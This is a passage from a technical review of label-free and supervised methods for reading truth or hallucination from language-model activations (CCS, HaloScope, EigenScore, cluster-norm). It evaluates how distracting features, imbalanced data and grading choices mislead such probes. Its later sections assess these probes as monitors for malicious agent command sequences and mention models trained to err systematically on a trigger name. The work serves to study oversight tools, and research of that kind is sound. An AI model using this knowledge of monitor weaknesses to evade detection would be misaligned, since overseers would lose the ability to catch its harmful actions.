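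Cho and colleagues applied this formula to TruthfulQA's supplied answers in nine models. Even with the score's sign chosen on the full dataset, the AUROCs ranged only from 0.511 to 0.578. With 817 correct and 817 incorrect answers, a random score's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and choosing the sign afterwards raises its average from 0.5 to 0.511. Six of the nine results are 0.516 or lower, so they give no evidence that intrinsic dimension carries information about truth in those models. Only GPT-2-Medium (0.578) and Qwen2-7B (0.561) are clearly above chance.

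LLM-Check, a 2024 detector, uses the activations of all the tokens in an answer instead of only the last. Its hidden score is the logarithm of the volume that these activations span, divided by the number of tokens. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) associates hallucinations with larger volumes. On GPT-2-Large, Cho and colleagues tried eight layers and got between 0.513 and 0.528, compared with 0.79 for the centroid rule after projection. They flipped the score's sign but don't explain whether they used labels to decide this or only wanted higher scores to mean correctness instead of hallucination. If they did use labels, a useless score would reach about 0.526 at the best of eight independent layers, so even the highest result may be luck.

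LLM-Check also has an attention score, based on how strongly each token attends to itself. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* associates hallucinations with higher attention scores, but *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite, that weak self-attention may indicate hallucination. Like LLM-Check, the second paper sets a threshold for each layer on a balanced validation set and keeps the best layer, which requires labels. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) tested the attention score on six question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, with results between about 0.49 and 0.67.

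### Why clustering finds topic before truth

Without labels, an algorithm can only look for whatever makes activations differ most, which in varied text is usually the subject or the wording. Suppose the activations for true and false statements about cities and chemical elements have two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 3 for cities and −3 for elements. The algorithm would pick the second coordinate because it varies more, and would therefore separate the statements by subject instead of truth.

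| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| True, city | (1, 3) |
| False, city | (−1, 3) |
| True, element | (1, −3) |
| False, element | (−1, −3) |

Splitting the statements by truth puts the two centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every statement is then 3 units from its centre, and the squared distances add up to 36. Splitting by topic puts the centres at (0, 3) and (0, −3). Every statement is then 1 unit from its centre, and the squared distances add up to 4. Since k-means minimises this total, it groups the statements by topic, even though truth shifts the activations by the same amount in both topics.

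Asking for four clusters instead of two would separate all four kinds of statement, but the algorithm would not show that the true statements about cities belong with the true statements about elements. Twenty topics would produce forty clusters, and matching them requires labels.

Yin and colleagues plotted generated answers from four datasets with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The truthful and untruthful answers formed vague clusters on two datasets and no clear clusters on the other two.

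Scores based on isolation would have another problem even if every statement were about the same topic. In the example, all four statements are 1 unit from the nearest topic centre, so cluster uncertainty gives them the same score. More generally, suppose the true and false activations form two equally large, bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. Reflecting every activation through the midpoint between the clouds swaps the true and false clouds but leaves all distances between activations unchanged. A score that depends only on those distances therefore has the same distribution in both classes, and its AUROC is 0.5.

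This is close to what Cho and colleagues found on TruthfulQA, where correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their average position. Because of this, the centroid rule works well on such data and outlier scores do not. Activation length can still separate the two groups if it is measured from zero rather than from the centre of the data, because one group may lie further from zero. That may be why it did best in two of the three models.

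A label-free score therefore needs some other difference between the classes, such as one class being rarer or more spread out. The methods with better results all rely on such differences.

### Intrinsic dimension on generated answers

Yin and colleagues had Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, not including TruthfulQA. They estimated intrinsic dimension from 500 neighbours, with a correction for uneven density. Without example answers in the prompt, intrinsic dimension had an average AUROC of 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.764 for the 13-billion one. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies among several sampled answers, averaged 0.694 and 0.736.

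Yin and colleagues' procedure uses few labels. They take the sign from the hypothesis and choose the layer just after the one with the highest total dimension. Labels influenced this layer rule indirectly, because they based it on the observation that detection performance peaks one or two layers after dimension does.

Cho and colleagues could not reproduce this success, perhaps partly because they used only 20 neighbours. Yin and colleagues found that performance improved with more neighbours and was highest when the neighbourhood included almost the whole dataset. At that size, the estimate is no longer very local. A remote point is about equally far from all other points, which gives it a high estimate, so the score probably partly measures how unusual an answer is overall.

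The comparison with supervised learning is less convincing. Yin and colleagues trained a neural network on 3,000 labelled answers per dataset, and it averaged only 0.614 with the smaller model. They take this as evidence that truth directions are hard to find in practice, but it could equally mean that the network was a poor choice. They do not report results for a centroid rule or logistic regression on the same answers.

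### HaloScope

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, use unlabelled answers to train a classifier. The method has four steps:

1. Collect answers that the model has generated, record the last-token activation of each, and subtract the average activation.
2. Find the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the activations vary most, using the singular value decomposition.
3. Give each answer the score ζ = (1/k) Σ_j σ_j (f·v_j)², where f is its centred activation and σ_j is the singular value of direction j. Treat answers above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as truthful.
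4. Train a small neural network on these provisional labels and use it to score new answers.

Squaring removes the need to decide which end of each direction means true, but the method instead assumes that hallucinations lie further from the average than truthful answers do. Du and colleagues justify this assumption by supposing that most answers are truthful.

Whether the assumption holds depends heavily on what fraction of the answers are hallucinated. If that fraction is π and the two class means are δ apart along v₁, the truthful mean is πδ from the overall mean and the hallucinated mean is (1 − π)δ from it. When 20 per cent of the answers are hallucinated, the squared distances are 0.04δ² and 0.64δ², so the hallucinated mean is much farther away. When half are hallucinated, the distances are equal and the class means no longer help. When most are hallucinated, the provisional labels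 tend to be reversed.

This could happen in practice. Yin and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B answered 66 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only 44 per cent of those in TydiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension dataset. HaloScope nevertheless has its best result on TydiQA-GP. Unless the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Du and colleagues used, is much more accurate on that dataset, the hallucinated answers must differ from the correct ones in some way other than being rare.

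Training on provisional labels can help even when many are wrong. Let a be the share of answers in the "hallucinated" group that are actually truthful, and b the share in the "truthful" group that are actually hallucinated. If the errors are unrelated to other features, the difference between the two group means is (1 − a − b)θ, where θ is the difference between the actual class means. With a and b both at 0.3, this difference is 60 per cent shorter than θ but points the same way. But HaloScope's errors are not random. Any feature that places an answer far from the average can get it labelled "hallucinated", and the network can learn that feature too.

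The table gives AUROCs for two models with about 7 billion parameters. The CCS scores come from a version that Du and colleagues trained on generated answers.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2-chat: HaloScope | LLaMA-2-chat: CCS | OPT: HaloScope | OPT: CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.732 | 0.639 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.636 | 0.724 | 0.539 |
| CoQA | 0.764 | 0.513 | 0.776 | 0.580 |
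| TydiQA-GP | 0.940 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.646 |

The way HaloScope assigns provisional labels seems to matter. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-chat, training the same kind of network on labels from semantic entropy gave only 0.660, and labels from CCS gave 0.691. Du and colleagues also labeled TruthfulQA answers using the directions v_j from TriviaQA, which gave 0.763. This result tests only whether the directions transfer, because they still trained the network on TruthfulQA answers.

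Correct labels for all the training answers raised the score on TruthfulQA from HaloScope's 0.786 to 0.810. The test set contains about 204 answers, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03. A different random split lowered HaloScope's score to 0.764. Using 500 unlabelled answers instead of 512 lowered it to 0.755, though such a small change should hardly matter. The results are therefore compatible with labels helping much more than this, or not at all.

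HaloScope also isn't entirely label-free. Du and colleagues choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold on a validation set of 100 question-answer pairs. Choosing settings by detection performance requires labels, though they do not describe these pairs as labelled. They also appear to have used the test results to choose which part of each layer to read, since the comparison behind that choice contains the same scores as the main results. For OPT on TruthfulQA, reading the block output would have given 0.690 rather than 0.732.

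One hundred labels are enough to fit a projected centroid rule that works well, at least on supplied answers. Du and colleagues do not report a score for a centroid rule fitted to their 100 validation answers, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled answers add.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure whether a model gives consistent answers. They sample ten answers to each question and take the last-token activation of each from the middle layer. After subtracting from each activation the average of its own coordinates, they compute the matrix Σ of dot products between the ten activations. With K answers, the EigenScore is

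(1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σ_i log λ_i

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix Σ + αI, and α = 0.001 prevents the logarithm of zero. This is the same kind of log-volume as LLM-Check's hidden score, but across several answers rather than the tokens of one.

For two answers whose activations have length 1 and cosine c, the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 + c and 1 − c. The EigenScore is about 0 for unrelated answers (c = 0) and −1.9 for nearly identical ones (c = 0.99). A high score means that the answers disagree, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of hallucination. They fix the layer and the sign in advance, so choosing them requires no labels.

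A model that repeats the same misconception ten times will get a low score, as if it were right. To address this, Chen and colleagues clip the most extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer while it generates answers, which is meant to reduce its overconfidence. They report that EigenScore beat the other methods they tested on CoQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. It led lexical similarity, which compares the words of the sampled answers, by up to 5.6 points on CoQA and 8.9 on SQuAD. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the probability of the answer worked best.

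Du and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-2-chat. It scored 0.740 on TriviaQA and 0.717 on CoQA, but only 0.519 on TruthfulQA, where consistent misconceptions are likely, and 0.464 on TydiQA-GP.

### Later methods

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, argue that unsupervised methods often rely on signals unrelated to factual correctness. Their method, IRIS, prompts the model to check a statement carefully, then trains a classifier on the resulting activations. Like HaloScope, it uses provisional labels, which it derives from the model's uncertainty. Srey and colleagues report that IRIS consistently beats earlier unsupervised methods. However, uncertainty may be a poor indicator of truth for misconceptions. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained to predict semantic entropy could not separate correct from incorrect answers.

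Other recent work looks at how activations change from layer to layer. Chain-of-Embedding is a training-free method that describes this path geometrically, and *D²HScore* (2025) names it as the method most similar to its own. *D-Score* (2026) looks for signs of hallucination in the shape of the path during a single pass through the model, without training a classifier or sampling several answers. It defines a hallucination as a claim in which the model has low internal belief, whether or not the claim is false, so it would not count a confidently held misconception.

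### Supplied and generated answers

The weak results on TruthfulQA and the better ones elsewhere come from different tasks. Cho and colleagues score a correct and an incorrect answer to every question, so the question's difficulty cannot help tell them apart. A dataset of generated answers usually contains one answer per question, and the model is more often wrong on hard questions, so a score can do well there by tracking question difficulty.

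Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions with 90 per cent accuracy and 1,000 hard ones with 30 per cent accuracy. A score that only distinguishes easy from hard questions would have an AUROC of 0.81, about as high as most of HaloScope's results. On supplied pairs, the same score would get exactly 0.5, because the correct and incorrect answers to each question would get the same score. EigenScore would also get 0.5, because it scores each question without using the supplied answers.

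Recognising hard questions helps someone who wants a warning before trusting an answer, but it is a different ability from telling true statements from false ones. The centroid rule did much worse on answers the model chose than on supplied ones, so generated answers are not easier for every method.

The test of correctness also differs, because TruthfulQA's supplied answers come with labels, whereas generated answers have to be marked. Yin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues mainly use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. They count an answer as correct if it scores about 0.5 or more. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because of its extra words, so it counts as wrong. A detector that responds to long answers would get credit for flagging it.

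Du and colleagues mainly use BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, but they also repeated part of their comparison with ROUGE-L. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-2-chat on TruthfulQA:

| Method | Marked with BLEURT | Marked with ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.673 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.470 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer is) | 0.568 | 0.426 |

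Changing only how answers were marked raised EigenScore from nearly useless to well above chance and lowered semantic entropy and perplexity to below 0.5. HaloScope stayed ahead under both ways of marking, but its lead over EigenScore shrank from 27 points to 7. Differences of 10 or 15 points between studies that mark answers differently are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

A direct comparison would involve sampling several answers to each question from a model, grading them by hand, and comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. This would show how much of intrinsic dimension's and HaloScope's performance remains when question difficulty can't help. EigenScore in its current form couldn't be tested this way, because it scores questions rather than answers.

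## Datasets in which another feature is stronger than truth

Label-free rules pick out whichever feature makes activations differ most. On many benchmarks that seems to be truth, partly because researchers choose short, uniform questions with equal numbers of each answer. Two studies built datasets in which something else stands out more than truth, such as a character's opinion or a speaker's politics. CCS, principal components and clustering often found that feature instead. Labels from an easier task helped on some of these datasets but not others.

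### Why the CCS loss does not single out truth

The case for CCS assumes that few features besides truth would give the two halves of a contrast pair opposite, confident answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do this. For example, suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that starts with a vowel, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible value, even though it answers "Yes" exactly when the question starts with a vowel.

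A second proof covers probes with less extreme outputs. If p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, replacing each output with one minus itself gives 0.2 and 0.7, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss falls from 0.09 to 0.04, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by squaring the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.04 before and after. Reversing a probe's answers to any set of questions therefore leaves the corrected loss unchanged, and reversing the right set turns any probe into a classifier for any property.

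Schouten and Bloem similarly write in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) that one would expect this kind of consistency from every binary variable.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that CCS finds them or that a linear probe can produce them. Linearity hardly restricts the probe on the training questions, because a linear probe usually has enough weights to give any balanced split of them a loss near zero. Most of those splits would be useless on new questions. A split that also works on new questions must correspond to something the model represents, and the loss does not favour truth over other such features. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the result depends on which feature is most prominent, and that this may vary with the model, the prompt and the optimiser.

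### How one added word can take over

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews by ending half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Each contrast pair consists of the same review labelled "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the other, with the same random word at the end of both. Subtracting one activation from the other should therefore cancel the word's effect.

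*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains why it may not. A model can represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. A coordinate might be 2 for "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed", and −2 for the other two combinations. Let another coordinate be 1 if the label fits the review and −1 if it doesn't. Both coordinates average zero over the "positive" versions and over the "negative" versions, so the usual normalisation leaves them alone. These are the differences between the two halves:

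| Review | Added word | Difference (truth, combination) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | (2, 4) |
| Positive | Shed | (2, −4) |
| Negative | Banana | (−2, 4) |
| Negative | Shed | (−2, −4) |

Along a unit vector (a, b), the variance of these differences is 4a² + 16b². Since a² + b² = 1, this equals 4 + 12b², which is largest when b is 1 or −1, so the top principal component is the combination coordinate. It separates "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly but classifies the sentiment correctly for only two of the four reviews.

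The top component switches abruptly from one feature to the other. If the combination coordinate were 0.9 instead of 2, the variance would be 4a² + 3.24b², and the top component would classify every review correctly. At 1.1, it would be right half the time, as it is at 2.

The other label-free rules have the same problem. With two clusters, k-means splits the differences by word, as it grouped the city and element statements by topic. A random direction in this plane splits them by word about 70 per cent of the time.

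With a weight vector of length one along the combination coordinate, CCS outputs 0.88 and 0.12 and has a loss of 0.014. Along the truth coordinate, it outputs 0.73 and 0.27 and has a loss of 0.072. Longer weight vectors bring both losses close to zero, so the feature CCS finds may depend on the starting point. Keeping the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, would not favour truth.

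The link between CCS and variance is general. If X and Y are the positions of the two halves along some direction and both average zero, the variance of their difference is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

Positions far from zero increase the first two terms and make the probe confident. Positions with opposite signs increase the last term and make the probe consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

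Ordinary text can have the same effect without a planted word. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first two principal components almost separate true from false statements about cities by layer 14, but *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports no such separation at any layer on two sets of more varied claims.

### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds. Their main model was Chinchilla, a text generator with 70 billion parameters. With the standard prompt, CCS, the top principal component and k-means all classified the film reviews well. Adding the random words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50 per cent. The principal component and k-means distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The CCS runs fell into two groups, and a substantial number of runs identified the random word 100 per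 cent of the time.

Logistic regression worked well in all the experiments, but its accuracy was measured on the training data and may therefore be too high. Probes with random weights served as the lower baseline.

The outcome varied with the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, a task about the topic of a text, Chinchilla's top principal component still tracked the correct answer and the second tracked the random word, so the principal component and k-means did well. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words than Chinchilla, but some CCS runs still picked out the words instead of the answer.

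In a more realistic test than adding random words to the end of a prompt, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several on T5-FLAN-XXL.

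It isn't clear that these probes represent what Alice thinks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the label at the end. Alternatively, the model may treat Alice's opinion as expert evidence and shift its own estimate of the sentiment towards it. A probe that matches her opinion would then be reading the model's estimate correctly.

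In another version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, but it never included her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla then reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies while performing relatively well on other topics. The principal component and k-means remained accurate.

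*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* did not replicate this result in three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, the principal component classified every company text correctly, and no CCS run followed Alice. The model's own answers did follow her, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96 to 39 per cent. Imitating her is a reasonable answer, since the question in the prompt is what Alice says. Here the label-free probe worked as intended, finding the right topic in the activations when the output was wrong.

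### A change of wording

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distracting feature. The default prompt asks whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true or false. A "literal" version first tells the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and a "professor" version attributes the answers to a Professor Smith who received those instructions. On Chinchilla, both versions improved accuracy, especially for the principal component and k-means. The differences between prompts were less consistent in the two T5 models.

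The same comparison on Mistral-7B, with a different set of claims, gave these accuracies:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Logistic regression does equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contain about the same information about truth. The wording probably changes how prominent that information is. With the literal or professor prompt, the principal component comes within 2 points of the supervised probe, but someone without labels could not tell which prompt to use.

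Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal component agree on more questions than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They take this as evidence that the CCS loss contributes little. But part of the agreement could arise simply because both methods fail on the hardest questions.

### Cluster-norm

Cluster-norm tries to remove distracting features before a label-free method looks for a direction. It has four steps:

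1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair to get the pair's midpoint.
2. Group the midpoints with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" versions from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" versions.
4. Run CCS or find the top principal component of the differences, as before.

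Midpoints are useful because truth mostly cancels in them, while features shared by both halves remain. In the film-review example, the truth and combination coordinates both average zero within every pair. A coordinate for the random word would keep its value, so the midpoints would separate the pairs into a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. The differences in the "Banana" cluster are (2, 4) and (−2, 4), with a mean of (0, 4). Subtracting this mean leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), where only the truth coordinate is nonzero.

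The table gives accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B. Logistic regression reached 0.94 with random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion.

| Added feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |

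The gains from cluster-norm are large for random words, but with Alice's opinion only CCS improves much. Results on five other models were broadly similar, except that cluster-norm made the probes worse on Phi-2 when the prompt included Alice's opinion. Cluster-norm had almost no influence on the effect of prompt wording, because there is no separate feature to remove there.

The method assumes that both answers are about equally common in each cluster, since normalising an unbalanced cluster distorts the truth signal just as normalising an unbalanced dataset does. Clusters can have as few as five pairs, so some imbalance is likely even when the whole dataset is balanced.

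Cluster-norm also requires the distracting feature to dominate the midpoints. In a later study that added a professor's opinion to mathematics problems, cluster-norm did not noticeably improve either CCS or the principal component, possibly because the midpoints of such varied problems differ mainly in subject matter. The clusters then wouldn't group the problems by which solution the professor supports.

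### Mathematics solutions with an added feature

That later study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), compares CCS, the top principal component and random directions with two kinds of labelled probe. The supervised probe, which serves as a ceiling, learns from correct labels for the task itself. The easy-to-hard probe learns only from Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers, in the hope that its direction also works on harder tasks. The models are the base versions of Llama 3.1, without instruction tuning.

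Canavan and colleagues make some choices that favour the label-free methods. They score these methods using whichever sign gives the higher AUROC, and they evaluate all probes at the layer where CCS does best on unmodified mathematics problems.

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Each prompt shows a correct and an incorrect solution and claims that one is more correct than the other. Canavan and colleagues add a feature to one solution, chosen at random. The feature is a professor's agreement with the answer, extra punctuation, or the use of past or future tense.

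With Llama 3.1 8B, the professor's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and the change of tense by less than 2. The ranking fits the idea that a feature lowers accuracy in proportion to its prominence in the activations, although Canavan and colleagues infer prominence from the drop in accuracy rather than measuring it separately.

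GSM8K is hard for label-free probes even without these additions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS classified 67 per cent of GSM8K solutions correctly with the best layer and sign, compared with 77 per cent for a method that searches for a set of labels that are mutually consistent according to the model. A drop of 10 points from 67 per cent would remove more than half of CCS's advantage over guessing.

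As with Alice, a model might reasonably treat the professor's opinion as evidence, so the loss of accuracy does not prove that the probes misread what the model represents as correct. The loss is still a problem for anyone who wants correct answers from the activations.

### Political statements and online comments

The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues use two uncorrelated labels for each statement, its factual correctness and its political leaning. They prompt the model to judge one of the two, so a good method would recover that label.

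When the prompt asked about political leaning, all methods agreed better with the labels for leaning than with the labels for truth, as they should. When it asked about factual correctness, every competing method except ensembles of principal components still agreed better with the labels for leaning. Even the easy-to-hard probe did so, although it was trained on labels for truth.

Some of this may happen because the model doesn't know whether the claims are true, rather than because the method picks up a stronger feature. A reader can often tell a speaker's politics from the wording, while checking a PolitiFact claim takes specific knowledge that a model with 8 billion parameters may lack. If the activations barely encode whether a claim is correct, any method will agree more with political leaning than with correctness. The supervised probe is the relevant comparison because it indicates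 how much a linear rule can read about correctness from the activations.

Results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. Each prompt contains a claim that a comment is toxic or that it is sexually explicit. When the claim was about sexual explicitness, the predictions of all but one of the label-free and easy-to-hard methods agreed with the toxicity labels about as well as with the sexual explicitness labels, or better. The exception was a prompting method that reuses the model's own earlier answers as examples.

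### Training sets with mostly one kind of answer

A monitor for rare failures has to learn from data that contains few of them. In theory, this should stop methods that use contrast pairs from working, because the usual normalisation removes more of the average effect of truth as the answers become more one-sided.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0 to 100 per cent, again with Llama 3.1 8B. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and the principal component did significantly worse than on balanced data, as expected. When all were incorrect, the two methods did at least as well as on balanced data, although normalisation should remove truth as thoroughly as it does when all are correct.

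A likely explanation is that the model misclassifies some solutions. Suppose the truth part of each difference is +1 if the model classifies the solution as correct and −1 if it classifies it as incorrect. If a small model misclassifies half of the incorrect solutions, the variance of this part among them is 1, as high as in a balanced set that the model classifies perfectly. If it misclassifies 10 per cent of the correct solutions, the variance among them is only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A direction for truth would then stand out more among the incorrect solutions. The methods would also depend on the model's errors, so a stronger model might do worse on such data.

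Canavan and colleagues also score these tests by ranking, which hides any harm that imbalance does to the threshold.

A more realistic test, Ctrl-Z, consists of sequences of ten commands that a system administrator might run. The malicious sequences download and run a dummy malware file. The training sets were 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, whose score doesn't depend on that training set, had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. CCS could reach 0.75 with the 8B model on balanced data.

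An AUROC of 0.87 is remarkable for a probe trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", but it is far too low for monitoring. By the bell-curve formula, the probe would catch about 23 per cent of malicious sequences at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and the 8B version would catch about 4 per cent.

In a post about the study, Canavan and colleagues report that label-free methods did poorly even on the balanced version of this dataset, and they attribute this to stronger features such as the length of the answer. A rule could also gain some accuracy by recognising the style of a weaker model, which wrote at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

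### Questions without a factual answer

Some claims are neither true nor false, such as a statement about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good truth score would put such claims in the middle, between correct and incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims of this kind. They measure relative confidence as

½ Var(G) / Var(X)

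where G is the set of scores on the mathematics solutions, P the set of scores on the political claims, and X a half-and-half mixture of the two. The variance of the mixture is ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)², where μ_G and μ_P are the two means.

If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1 and every political claim 0, relative confidence is 0.5/0.5, or 100 per cent. If half of the political claims instead score 1 and the other half −1, it falls to 50 per cent. If they all score 4, it is 0.5/4.5, or 11 per cent.

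Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60 per cent. Their confidence was about as high on political opinions as on arithmetic. The supervised probe did well on both measures, but it was trained on political claims with a target halfway between true and false.

CCS failed by separating mathematics from politics. One would expect that difference to be the largest in such a mixture, and Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing two such different kinds of text is unrealistic. The prompting method that reuses the model's own answers classified all the politically liberal claims as correct.

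### Ensembles and borrowed labels

If truth is the second or tenth strongest feature, a method that considers many directions might still find it. Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 directions, either principal components or random ones, and weighted the directions in two ways. Consensus weighting, which needs no labels, goes through the directions one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples. The other scheme gives more weight to directions that classify the "larger than" statements well.

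On LIAR, only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness rather than politics, but they did not do the same on Civil Comments. A weakness of consensus weighting is that if most of the directions respond to the strongest feature, their consensus will too.

Weighting by easy labels is also not very selective. The weights are proportional to e^(10(A − 0.5)), where A is a direction's AUROC on the easy task. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5, but if the other 127 directions are all at 0.5, together they hold 70 per cent of the weight. Directions with high variance also influence the sum more. Rescaling the scores to equal variance did not fix this, and made the results on the professor's opinions worse.

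Canavan and colleagues also trained one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy one. This probe and the ensembles sometimes did better than the existing methods, but neither solved any of the problems reliably.

### Can a few labels rule out the wrong feature?

A defender of label-free methods can reply that users don't have to accept the strongest feature. They could find several candidate directions without labels, then use a few labelled examples to pick the one that corresponds to truth. In principle, this selection takes very few labels. A feature unrelated to truth has a 1 in 512 chance of classifying ten labelled examples perfectly, if either sign is allowed. A search through 127 such features would turn up a false match about a quarter of the time with ten labels, and less than 1% of the time with 15.

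The calculation assumes that truth is among the candidates and that the wrong features vary independently of truth in the labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues dispute that there will be few candidates. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and all of these beliefs could pass the same consistency tests.

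The second assumption is a bigger problem for easy labels. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so we cannot use them to tell whether a direction responds to leaning. Suppose a direction's score is the truth value (1 or −1) plus three times the political leaning (also 1 or −1). On number comparisons, the leaning is constant, so the direction ranks every statement correctly. On political statements, the sign of the score depends entirely on leaning, so the direction gets the truth of half the statements wrong. This may have happened to the easy-to-hard probe on LIAR.

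Using several easy datasets helps only if the wrong feature varies in at least one of them. In preliminary tests on the modified GSM8K problems, Canavan and colleagues added more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets to the training data and got results similar to those with "larger than" alone. None of those datasets includes a professor's opinion. Liu and colleagues used 41 datasets that were far more varied, and training on them improved accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

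The best evidence for the reply comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, which trains models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89 per cent of the AUROC lost when the models gave untruthful answers. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75 per cent. A probe trained on labels for easier questions can therefore work on harder questions from the same kind of task.

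Labels from the task itself work better still, with logistic regression reaching 0.94 on reviews with random words. But anyone with a hundred such labels can compute two class centroids and may not need a label-free method. The hard case is a task that people can't label, with a rival feature such as "what people believe" that matches truth on every question they can label, because no number of labels on those questions would separate the two features.

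## What a supervised probe should be compared with

A trained probe can separate true from false statements for reasons that have little to do with truth or training. The activations may be so easy to separate that most directions work, the wording alone may predict the labels, or the difference between the average activations of the two classes may be enough to tell them apart. Each baseline in the table lacks something that the trained probe has, so comparing the probe with that baseline tests one of these explanations.

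| Baseline | What it lacks | What follows if it matches the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Training, and labels except for the sign | The activations are so easy to separate that the score is weak evidence for the probe's method |
| Text-only classifier | The language model | The wording gives the answers away |
| Centroid rule | Training | Training adds nothing to the shift between the class means |
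| Label-free direction | Labels for finding the direction | Truth, or something that accompanies it, stands out unaided |
| The model's own answer | Activations and labels | Reading the activations brings no benefit on these statements |

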